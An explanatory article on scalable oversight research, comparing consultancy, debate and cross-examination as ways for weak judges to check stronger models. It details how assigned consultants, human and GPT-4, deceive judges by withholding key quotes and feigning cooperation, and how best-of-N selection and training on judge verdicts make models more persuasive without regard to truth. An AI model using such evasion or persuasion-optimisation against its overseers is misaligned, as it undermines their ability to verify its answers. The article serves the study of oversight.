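# Weak judges questioning stronger models through consultancy and cross-examination

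## What does it mean for a weak judge to question a stronger model?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks where the supervisor cannot check the answers alone. It arises because the usual ways of training language models depend on someone judging the model's output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if those people cannot tell true answers from false ones, training will teach the model to sound truthful. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) adds that an advanced model may learn to exploit its judge's biases.

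In consultancy, a weak judge questions a consultant and then decides whether to believe it. The judge is a person or language model that knows less, or can do less, than the consultant. The consultant is a stronger model, or sometimes a better-informed person, that argues for one answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline to compare debate against. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that anyone who reads a chatbot's answer, asks a few follow-up questions and then accepts or rejects it is already in something like a consultancy.

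### Supervision without a conversation

A weak supervisor can also skip the talking and just supply labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy. That model then labelled fresh examples, mistakes included, and they fine-tuned a much larger model on the result. Finally they fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

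$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, plain fine-tuning recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that favoured confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

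Later results are mixed. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that models trained on weak labels still perform worse than models trained on correct ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment on two small Qwen models in which human researchers reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 and a team of Claude agents reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production.

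The supervisor in this method gets no new information. If the small model misreads an example, it writes down the wrong label, and researchers hope the student can already answer correctly. Questioning is meant to improve the judge's own verdict before anyone trains on it or acts on it.

### One session, round by round

In an invented science-fiction story several thousand words long, Ilsa, the mechanic on a remote space station, switches off the station's beacon. The judge is asked why. Answer A, which is correct, is that she wants to hide the station from raiders. Answer B is that she wants to save power for the greenhouse. The judge sees the question and both answers but never the story, while the consultant has the whole text.

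In assigned consultancy, the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. Suppose this consultant is assigned B without the judge knowing.

Under the rules of Michael and colleagues, who used only human judges, the judge starts by stating a probability for each answer. Here both will be close to 50%, since the judge hasn't read the story and can't guess its plot. The consultant then writes up to 1,500 characters in favour of B. Up to 500 of them may be verified quotes, which are excerpts that the software has confirmed to be in the story. The consultant quotes a line about the greenhouse lamps having been dim all week, and argues that Ilsa needed the power. The software confirms that the line is in the story, but doesn't check whether it has anything to do with the beacon.

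The judge then gets up to 750 characters for questions, doubts or demands. It also updates its probabilities, which the consultant can see, and chooses whether to continue. Suppose the judge has moved to 65% for B and asks whether any other ship was nearby that night. The consultant cannot pass off an invented sentence as a verified quote, but it can choose which real ones to use, and it picks a line from an earlier chapter stating that no vessel had docked for a month. The line is true but irrelevant, because the raiders were approaching, not docking. A sharper judge would ask for the sentence just before Ilsa reaches for the switch. The rules do not require the consultant to supply it, but if the consultant quotes a different line, the judge can treat the evasion as a clue.

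The session ends when the judge decides it has heard enough, and its last probabilities are the verdict. Its score is

$$\log_2(p) - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times it chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge that continues twice and finishes at 80% for A scores −0.42. Finishing at 80% for B after the same two rounds scores −2.42, and a judge that says 50/50 at the start and walks away scores −1. Over many sessions the logarithm makes honesty about one's own uncertainty the best policy. The small charge per round stops the judge from asking questions until the consultant has quoted the entire story.

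Other experiments vary these rules. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as consultants and fixed the length at three rounds, with at most 300 words per argument. They told the judge to trust only verified quotes. They also tested consultants arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one, and averaged the judge's accuracy across the two cases.

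### What the other protocols change

In open consultancy, the consultant reads the story and chooses for itself whether to defend A or B. The term has two meanings. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, coined it for a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible, whose choice of side serves as the final answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, dropped the training and kept only those of their assigned sessions in which the consultant was defending the answer it would have given anyway. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note both meanings and follow the looser one. The difference matters when interpreting results, because a model that hasn't been trained to persuade is an easier opponent. In both versions, the judge's accuracy depends on how often the consultant is right.

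Double consultancy gives the judge two consultants, one for A and one for B, who do not reply to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, devised it to separate two things that debate combines: a case for the other answer, and an opponent who attacks the first case. Their judge asks no questions, even with a single consultant, so the paper's results concern one-sided argument and provide little evidence about questioning.

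Debate restores an opponent that can attack the argument. Two models argue before the judge, one for each answer, and each can read what the other said in earlier rounds. The debater for A could point out that a ship need not dock to be a threat. The judge only reads in the plain form, but in interactive debate it can also question the debaters between rounds. The 2023 debates of Michael and colleagues were interactive by that definition, although they call them simply debates.

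A judge can cross-examine without adding a speaker, by using its turns to ask a series of follow-up questions that test whether a claim is consistent with the speaker's other answers. The judge might ask early on how much power the station had in reserve, and two rounds later ask why Ilsa could not wait until morning. If the reserves were full, the greenhouse explanation becomes doubtful. The method is appealing because the judge only has to notice that two statements cannot both be true, and does not have to know why Ilsa did it. People do this unprompted. Participants in a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues listed cross-examining the model among their strategies, as Recchia and colleagues recount.

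Direct answering removes the stronger model altogether. The judge reads the question and the two answers and picks one.

### Two ways of being weaker

The judge of the beacon question is weak because it can't see the story. This is an information gap, a difference that comes from text or data only the consultant can see. Giving the judge the story would close the gap. Khan and colleagues say that access to information is the only difference between strong and weak in their set-up.

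When there is a capability gap, the judge and the stronger model see the same material, but the model can do more with it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) show the judge a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle together with a proposed solution. The judge has all the relevant information but has difficulty checking the solution. Carro and colleagues also hide no text, and set Claude Opus 4.5 against human non-experts and less capable models on questions about little-known developments in science and technology.

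Results for one gap do not carry over easily to the other, partly because the judge uses the model's replies differently in each. When the judge lacks a text, a single quoted sentence can settle the question, and software can verify that the quote is real. Khan and colleagues found that judges were less accurate without these quotes, and they warn that without verified evidence a model defending the wrong answer could make up a rival version of the story. When the gap is in reasoning, software usually can't verify a step this way, so the judge has to check the step itself, even though it is bad at checking reasoning.

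How the consultant can mislead also depends on what the judge can see. If the text is hidden from the judge, the consultant can mislead by leaving things out, even if every sentence it says is true. It has less to leave out when the judge can see the whole problem, so it has to mislead through its argument. A judge that is good at asking for missing lines may be unable to find a subtle gap in a proof.

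Kenton and colleagues tested 2024 models on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge and on tasks where the judge could see everything. When the article was hidden, debate beat direct answering for all but the weakest judge. When the judge could see everything, debate brought a small advantage or none. Giving the judge the article produced the best results on the hidden-article tasks. Some of the success in hidden-text experiments therefore probably comes from getting pieces of the text to the judge, which is useful but is not the same as helping it reason. An overseer of a very capable model would both have less information than the model and be worse at reasoning.

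### What a judge's accuracy has to beat

A judge's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the judge's accuracy when answering directly. In one of Carro and colleagues' debate conditions, GPT-5.2 as judge was right 90.4% of the time, but it was already right 84.85% of the time before reading any arguments. The 90.4% figure alone would therefore overstate how much debate helped.

The baseline can also be too easy to beat. A judge that cannot see the story is close to guessing when it answers directly, so almost any contact with someone who has read the story will help. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call this the weak baseline problem in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Khan and colleagues address it by also measuring the accuracy of a judge that reads the text, then reporting how much of the gap between the baseline and that accuracy each protocol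 closes. This fraction is the same as the performance gap recovered (PGR) in weak-to-strong training.

Simple deference could also explain why people do better with a model's help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 2022 study, in which people working with a model had beaten both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were significantly less likely to answer correctly. Perhaps the successful participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise took the model's word. People may talk longer about questions they find hard, so the pattern does not prove that the longer conversations did harm. But it leaves open how much of the original gain came from questioning the model.

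Assigned consultancy guards against deference because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always defers is right only half the time. Overall accuracy can still hide large differences between judges because it averages two rates: how often the judge accepts a consultant who is right, and how often it rejects one who is wrong. A judge at 75% on both has an accuracy of 75%. A judge that accepts every right consultant and half of the wrong ones has the same accuracy, but only the first judge is much of a safeguard against wrong answers. The difference is serious for training because, as Elasky and colleagues note, accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

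The win rate, the share of cases in which the judge sides with the consultant, right or wrong, helps reveal this. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, before they trained it as a judge, sided with the consultant 72% of the time. Half of the consultants were defending wrong answers, so in 100 sessions at most 50 of those 72 agreements could have been correct. The judge therefore made at least 22 errors, and its accuracy could not have exceeded 78%.

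Once the consultant chooses its own answer, the protection goes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the model picks a side and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right side more than 90% of the time, so blind trust would have scored over 90% while providing no oversight whatever. Their alternative is to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

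$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing a model defend it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability it assigns to the false answer after hearing a model defend that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge that always believes the model assigns 1 in both cases, so its score is zero.

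### Evidence or persuasion

Both theory and experiments give some reason to expect questions to help. In the computer science theory of interactive proofs, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust, and Zhang and colleagues try to extend this theory to people questioning language models. In the reading experiments, the judge simply asks for the missing line and sometimes gets it. Michael and colleagues describe cases where careful questioning drew out the right evidence, though they expect this to become harder as consultants get better at obscuring it. When Khan and colleagues gave language-model judges more rounds, consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive and accuracy rose.

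The rival expectation is that each reply gives the consultant another chance to persuade the judge. The judge's questions reveal its doubts to the consultant, which under the 2023 rules can also see the judge's probabilities change. Zhang and colleagues point out that the consultant's answers can also influence which questions come next. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared a judge that read a single argument with one that could talk to the consultant. Truth had a smaller advantage over falsehood when the judge could talk to the consultant, even smaller than when the judge ignored the consultant completely. The demonstration used 100 questions and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so it shows that interaction can backfire but not how often.

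*Open consultancy* states that a judge who hears only one side can beat chance only if the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one. A commenter on the post replied that nothing guarantees this when the judge isn't an expert. Someone could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept whichever it was.

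Questioning is worthwhile if further rounds lower the judge's belief in consultants with wrong answers more than in consultants with right ones. If the replies mainly persuade, both groups' win rates should rise, and the judge may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

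## Can people get the truth out of one unreliable expert by asking questions?

The simplest way to find out is to let people chat with a fallible assistant and count how many hard questions they get right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) did this with a 52-billion-parameter language model trained to be a helpful assistant. The model was not instructed to mislead anyone, but it often made mistakes.

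Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants must get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts judge how well they did only at the end. In this experiment, the answer keys of two existing question sets replaced the experts.

One set was MMLU, exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant parts.

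On MMLU, people averaged 57% alone and 75% when talking with the model, while the model's best score by itself was 66%. On QuALITY, people averaged 49% alone and 77% with the model, while the model's best score by itself was 67%. On both tasks, people talking with the model scored at least 9 percentage points higher than either did alone.

The samples were tiny, though, with five participants per task. The researchers dropped one from each task because that person did too well unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) to count as a non-expert. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the model is no help. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which a real overseer wouldn't have, so people could learn which ways of questioning worked.

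### What people asked, and what they still got wrong

An MMLU conversation averaged about 11 turns and two resets. A reset wiped the model's memory of the conversation but left the text on the participant's screen. This was useful because the model's later replies tended to stay consistent with its early mistakes. Some participants asked the model separately whether each answer option was true or false, reset it each time, and compared the replies. Others asked for facts and definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer from the model would not bias them. On QuALITY, participants asked for a quotation and then searched the story for it.

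These tactics had limits. One participant had to say which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The correct answer was authoritarian. The participant asked the model about each option in a new conversation. In one reply, the model ranked democratic leadership first and autocratic leadership in the middle. In the next, it ranked "participative" leadership first and authoritarian leadership last. The replies were inconsistent, but neither ranked authoritarian leadership first, and the participant chose democratic. Comparing replies can expose an error that appears in only some of them, but it helps much less when the model makes the same error every time.

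Access to the model also made people more confident. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, and the mismatch between confidence and accuracy doubled, though it shrank on QuALITY. Even when the participants' pooled votes reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY.

A later experiment did not reproduce the gain over the model. Recchia and colleagues, whose reanalysis had suggested that deference explained part of the 2022 result, recruited 192 people to answer questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They taught participants the tactics that had seemed to work in 2022. Each person got four questions, exactly three of which GPT-3.5 answered correctly on its own. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model every time.

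Each participant got one wrong answer from the model, so there were 192 cases where questioning could have led someone to the right answer. People answered correctly in 72 of them. In 20 of the 72, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of all 192 cases, the participant got there through questioning, by drawing out contradictory information, piecing the answer together from several replies, or both.

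### An expert who may be lying

An assistant that errs by accident is a fairly easy test for a judge. Michael and colleagues replaced it with an advocate who knew the story and was told to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. They wanted to know how judges would fare against future AI systems that argue better than those of 2023, so they used skilled people as stand-ins.

Nineteen people at New York University served as both judges and advocates. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023, some with GPT-4 as the advocate.

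The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY and were about mid-century science fiction stories. Most readers who had only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while every reader with unlimited time got them right. The researchers also removed questions that could be answered from a sentence or two of context, so a consultant could rarely settle a question with one quote. Judges had almost no basis for choosing an answer at the start, and in 91% of debates their opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

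Each debater could write only 750 characters per turn, including 250 of verified quotes. To keep the comparison with debate fair, the researchers gave a lone consultant twice that space, so the judge could receive as much argument and evidence per round from one consultant as from two debaters.

Michael and colleagues call consultancy a worst-case variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In both, a non-expert has to assess a single expert whose statements may be false. Ordinary training can produce dishonesty as a side effect, for example when a model learns to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, but consultancy requires the expert to be dishonest in half of all sessions. This is harsher than everyday use, where a model trained on feedback may be right far more than half the time. But the even split gives judges the same starting odds in consultancy as in debate.

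### Accuracy, confidence and the cost of rounds

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |

Judges who questioned a single human expert did far better than the 50% expected from guessing. Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some of the questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys. Human consultancy closed a little over half of the gap between guessing and that ceiling, and human debate closed about four-fifths. On average, judges saw only 5.8% of the story text in human consultancies and 3.5% in human debates.

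Under the scoring rule, $\log_2(p) - 0.05t$, a judge who says 50/50 and leaves immediately gets −1. Human consultancies scored −1.24 on average, so by this measure the judges would have done better to answer 50/50 without asking any questions.

Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for rounds, which pushes the average clearly below −1. But four rounds subtract at most 0.2, and without the penalty the average would still be around −1.04. That is odd for judges who were right three times out of four. A judge with that record who reported 74% confidence every time would average −0.83.

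Overconfidence explains the difference. A judge who is 99% sure loses almost nothing when right but scores −6.64 when wrong, before any penalty for rounds. A judge who claimed 99% every time and was right in 74% of sessions would average −1.74. The real judges fell between these two cases, so their mistakes cancelled most of what they had gained from correct verdicts.

The calibration error in the table measures the same weakness. To compute it, the researchers group verdicts by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with how often its verdicts were right, and average the differences. In human consultancy, the average difference was 17 percentage points. Judges were overconfident at almost every confidence level in human consultancy, whereas in human debate they were too cautious below 90%. Above 90%, they were overconfident in all four conditions, which would matter a great deal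 to anyone who planned to act only on verdicts judges felt sure of.

### Honest and dishonest consultants

Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74% and about half the consultants were honest, so judges must have believed the honest ones nearly nine times in ten. Judges tended to trust consultants, which helped the dishonest ones.

Unlike with human consultants, judges questioning GPT-4 reached the right verdict more often when it defended a wrong answer (87% of sessions) than when it defended the right one (74%). The win rate, meaning the share of sessions in which the judge sided with the consultant, works out at roughly 64% for the human consultants and about 44% for GPT-4, although each defended the right answer about half the time.

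GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. It quoted 169 characters of new text per round, out of a possible 500, while human consultants quoted 402. About a quarter of what it quoted was repetition. When it had to defend a wrong answer, it sometimes revealed the right one, and judges learned to draw this out by asking it to summarize the whole story or make the case for the other answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches a clumsy lie can be almost certain the consultant is defending the wrong answer. An honest consultant never tells such a lie, so the judge gets no equally clear evidence that the answer is right.

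One session shows how an honest consultant could lose. GPT-4 argued, correctly, that a story never reveals why a murderer is hunting the hero. The judge asked for evidence against the rival answer, that the murderer worked against the hero's transport company. Quotations can't easily prove that a story leaves something out. The judge grew suspicious because GPT-4 offered evidence only when asked, and finished 99% sure of the wrong answer.

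Catching GPT-4 also seems to have taken a particular skill, since in the researchers' statistical model, judges differed much more in GPT-4 consultancy than in any other condition. The 87% figure describes a 2023 model whose training had rewarded helpfulness and honesty, which Michael and colleagues suspect made it a worse deceiver. Judges would lose their best clue if the model lied more competently.

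### What good questioning drew out

The clearest success among the published transcripts involves *Muck Man*, a story in which people can have their bodies altered to survive on other planets. The question was what the main benefit of becoming one of these "changelings" is. The human consultant argued for superhuman powers, but the right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

The consultant first quoted part of a sentence about the advantages of changeling bodies being "greater". The judge asked for the surrounding text. The consultant gave a few words from before the fragment and none from after it, then moved on to colourful passages about gliding and jumping. By the sixth exchange, the judge was 75% sure of the wrong answer. Stopping there would have given a score of −2 before the penalty for rounds.

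The judge kept returning to the missing text. Each verified quote carried numbers marking its position in the story, so the judge could see where the gaps were and asked the consultant to fill them in order of priority. The consultant quoted the words just before and after one crucial clause but skipped the clause itself, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling." The judge noticed and demanded the missing words.

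The judge's probability for the wrong answer dropped from 65% to 40% when the consultant dodged, then to 10% when the clause appeared. The consultant made nine speeches in the session, and the judge scored about −0.6.

The judge's persistence only partly explains this outcome. The position numbers let the judge turn a vague suspicion into a specific demand, and the quote tool prevented the consultant from inventing a harmless sentence to fill the gap. The judge also treated the consultant's evasion as evidence. But Michael and colleagues describe this outcome as atypical for consultancies.

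### What defeated it

A longer interrogation failed on a spy story called *The Cool War*. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold weapons to two Cubans. He meant to use the Cubans as scapegoats, but the consultant had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The consultant had a strong quote for this, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States.

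The judge did many sensible things. They asked what an opponent would cite, and the consultant mentioned that the Cubans end up under arrest but called this a "tough sell". The judge refused to accept any more unverified quotations. They asked for a summary, then for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but neither passage had anything to do with the arms sale. After eleven speeches, the judge said that evidence might still be hidden, settled on 60% for the wrong answer, and finished with a score of about −1.8.

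The decisive passage, in the middle, describes how Pashkov pockets an invoice while visiting the Cubans and later drops it in a stolen car, which leads the police to them. The consultant quoted the first half of this passage in the third speech, without comment. When two human debaters argued the same question, the debater for the scapegoat answer quoted the part about the planted invoice, and after three rounds the judge gave the right answer a 99% probability.

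Judges in consultancy have to know what to ask for. In *Muck Man*, the consultant's quotes left a visible gap in a relevant paragraph. In *The Cool War*, nothing pointed to the stolen car, and sampling the ends of the story was little better than chance. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The percentages in their error table imply that judges got about 25 human consultancies wrong, so 52% is around 13 sessions.

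Other mistakes were the judge's own. In 24% of the lost consultancies, the consultant appealed to a false intuition the judge already had, and in 20% the judge overlooked a clear argument for the right answer. Another 20% involved honest consultants who failed to present important evidence. One session could fall into several categories. Stopping after a single round contributed to only 8% of the mistakes in consultancies, compared with a quarter of those in debates.

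Sometimes the judge had the evidence and let the consultant explain it away. In one GPT-4 session, the question was why a man never leaves his apartment building, and GPT-4 had to argue that he was locked in. When asked for a summary, it said the building was isolated by fear of radiation, which was the right answer. The judge noticed this and pressed the point. GPT-4 replied that radiation was only background and that a broken elevator had trapped the man that day. Several exchanges later, the judge assigned an 80% probability to the wrong answer.

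The participants discussed their methods in regular feedback sessions, and both sides improved. Judges learned to request the text around a quote, ask for evidence disproving the other answer, and challenge the consultant with their own case for that answer. Dishonest consultants learned that they could say there was no evidence for the other side when a judge asked for it. They also learned to seem cooperative, especially once the judge became suspicious. A judge who cannot see the text has no direct way to tell whether a consultant is being helpful or only pretending to be. The judges agreed that human consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than human debates.

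### How much weight the comparison can bear

Michael and colleagues introduced the four conditions in stages, starting with debates in February 2023, then developing consultancy in June and adding GPT-4 in July. Participants came and went during this time. By the time regular feedback sessions started, the participants were experienced at human debate but still learning how to handle consultants. That may have made consultancy look worse than it would have if judges had been equally practised at both.

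The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant, but narrowly. The p-value was 0.04, or 0.0487 after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges. Their main test also treats every session as independent, although many shared a story and some shared a question. A few different verdicts could have made the gap statistically insignificant.

All the judges could ask questions, so there is no comparison group that couldn't. The 74% therefore reflects the arguments, the verified quotes and the questions together. The *Muck Man* transcript shows that questions can improve a verdict, but the experiment cannot show how often they did so across all 96 human consultancies, or how often they gave a lying consultant a useful hint.

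The judges also had no prior opinions about the stories, which were invented, whereas *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later studied people with settled views on COVID-19. The experiment tested only an information gap, not a capability gap.

Michael and colleagues also conclude from the table that as advocates become more skilled, debate improves and consultancy gets worse. When humans replaced GPT-4 as advocates, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human one, so these numbers alone are weak evidence. The contrast between honest and dishonest consultants makes the conclusion more plausible, because human consultants were much better than GPT-4 at defending wrong answers. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues later found that judges agreed more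 often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

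## What happens to the judge when the consultant is optimised to persuade?

In Michael and colleagues' experiments, skilled people deceived judges far more often than GPT-4 did, which suggests that judges lose accuracy as consultants get better at arguing. This is hard to test with people, because nobody can make a human debater slightly more persuasive and then repeat the session, but researchers can do this with language models. In 2024, Khan and colleagues made model consultants more persuasive in steps and recorded how often the judge still reached the right answer.

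### Selecting the most persuasive argument

The task was the hidden-story one from the human experiment. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played both consultant and judge.

Software again checked the consultant's quotes against the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The judge still saw quotes that didn't match word for word, but they were labelled as unverified.

A lone consultant was again allowed twice as many words as each debater, with at most 900 words of argument per transcript. The limits also helped because the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. At first, Khan and colleagues could not tell whether a change to their methods had produced better arguments or only longer ones.

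Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to make the consultant more persuasive. The consultant writes N versions of its next argument. Another model, which like the judge cannot read the story, estimates how likely it would be to pick the consultant's answer after reading each version. Only the version with the highest estimate goes into the transcript. They tried values of N up to 32, though the gains for GPT-4-Turbo levelled off after 16. They also had models criticise and rewrite their own side's arguments, which helped less.

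The rating model is not given the correct answer, so this procedure rewards neither truth nor falsehood. The rating model and the judge were both GPT-4-Turbo, so the consultant was in effect optimised against a copy of its judge.

### How accurate the judges were

With N set to 16, the results were as follows:

| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
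| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Even when the consultant was selected for persuasiveness, both kinds of judge did better than with no help. The language model gained only six points, or about three questions on a test of 47. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so consultancy closed about an eighth of the gap between answering without the story and answering with it, and debate closed nearly two-thirds. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate again beat both consultancy and direct answering.

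People gained much more from consultancy, but the comparison is rough. Their 60% comes from a separate, later round with 24 questions, so some of the 18-point difference may be due to which questions they were asked.

The human results come from 21 judges, chosen for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. In some consultancies the judges questioned the consultant themselves, and in others they read a transcript of GPT-4-Turbo questioning it. Khan and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two versions, so the judges' own questions apparently drew out little more than the model's did.

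The researchers then read every session that a human judge got wrong. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In another 14%, the judge accepted the wrong answer even though the consultant had offered no plausible evidence. Michael and colleagues had found the first failure in 52% of misjudged consultancies with human consultants, although each team did its own labelling.

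As in the human experiment, a judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not easily tell whether the consultant was honest or evasive. Some judges handled this much better than others. Accuracy varied widely between them when the consultant was wrong, but far less when it was right.

### Why a consultant that nearly always wins leaves the judge guessing

The win rate counts the judge's agreement with right and wrong consultants alike. Let $r$ be the share of right consultants that the judge believes, and $w$ the share of wrong ones. In assigned consultancy each kind makes up half of the sessions, so

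$$\text{win rate} = \frac{r + w}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{r + (1 - w)}{2}$$

Believing a wrong consultant raises the win rate and lowers accuracy by the same amount. Take 100 invented sessions, 50 with a right consultant and 50 with a wrong one:

| Consultant | Right ones believed | Wrong ones believed | Win rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 42 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 60% | 74% |
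| Heavy selection | 49 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 90% | 58% |
| Irresistible | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 50% |

When the consultant's win rate is above 50%, the judge's accuracy can be at most 150% minus the win rate. At a 90% win rate, accuracy can therefore be at most 60%, however good the judge's reasons are.

Khan and colleagues observed the same sequence in their real sessions. As N rose, consultants won more often, but those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Arnesen and colleagues report that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which is consistent with its accuracy of 54%.

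Some of the decline in the judge's accuracy is arithmetic, because accuracy has to be close to 50% once a consultant wins nearly always. At moderate win rates, accuracy could rise or fall, and it falls only if consultants arguing for the wrong answer gain more than those arguing for the right one. The main empirical finding is therefore that the gains were unequal. The published trend line overstates how much the data alone show, because the researchers added an artificial point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy before fitting it. That point is true by definition and was not measured from any consultant.

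Khan and colleagues attribute the unequal gains to the models' training. A model trained on human feedback already argues well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones, so selection can improve its arguments for wrong answers more. Their debate data offer some support for this explanation. When GPT-4-Turbo rated 16 candidate arguments, its ratings varied more for the wrong answer than for the right one, and picking the best candidate gains more when quality varies more.

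In debate, the same selection had the opposite effect on accuracy. Because one debater's win is the other's loss, an easily persuaded judge cannot drift towards believing everyone. Accuracy instead depends on which side benefits more from better arguing. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament with 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and rewriting. Debaters did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. The judge was more accurate when two copies of a stronger debater argued against each other. Arnesen and colleagues caution that the trend is ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4.

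A smaller test with human judges supports the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues gave the judges two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, on 32 new questions. Judges' accuracy depended less on whether the consultant argued for the right or wrong answer than it had with GPT-4-Turbo, which suggests that the weaker consultants were less persuasive. Judges were also less accurate when the weaker models debated.

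Taking the majority verdict from several runs of a GPT-4-Turbo judge raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it slightly in consultancy. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, so it doesn't help when a judge defers to the consultant and makes the same error each time.

### Training on the judge's verdict

Unlike best-of-N, which can only choose among arguments the model would have written anyway, training changes what the model writes. Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its judge's verdicts, once as a debater and once as a consultant.

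The researchers first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on verdicts that people had given in the two earlier reading experiments, to correct its tendency to side with consultants. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, and its stated confidence better predicted whether it was right.

The Llama model first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. Then, at each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side and continued the session from both. The reward for each speech was the judge's confidence in that side at the end. Training pushed the model to prefer the first speech over the second with probability

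$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(r_1 - r_2)\big)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly a difference counts. For consultancy $\gamma$ was 10. If one speech led to 70% confidence and the other to 60%, the target was $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. The right answer never entered the calculation.

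Training made both the debater and the consultant more convincing. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultant's win rate with the judge rose from 36% to about 50%. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the untrained ones. The judge's accuracy with consultants showed no trend over training.

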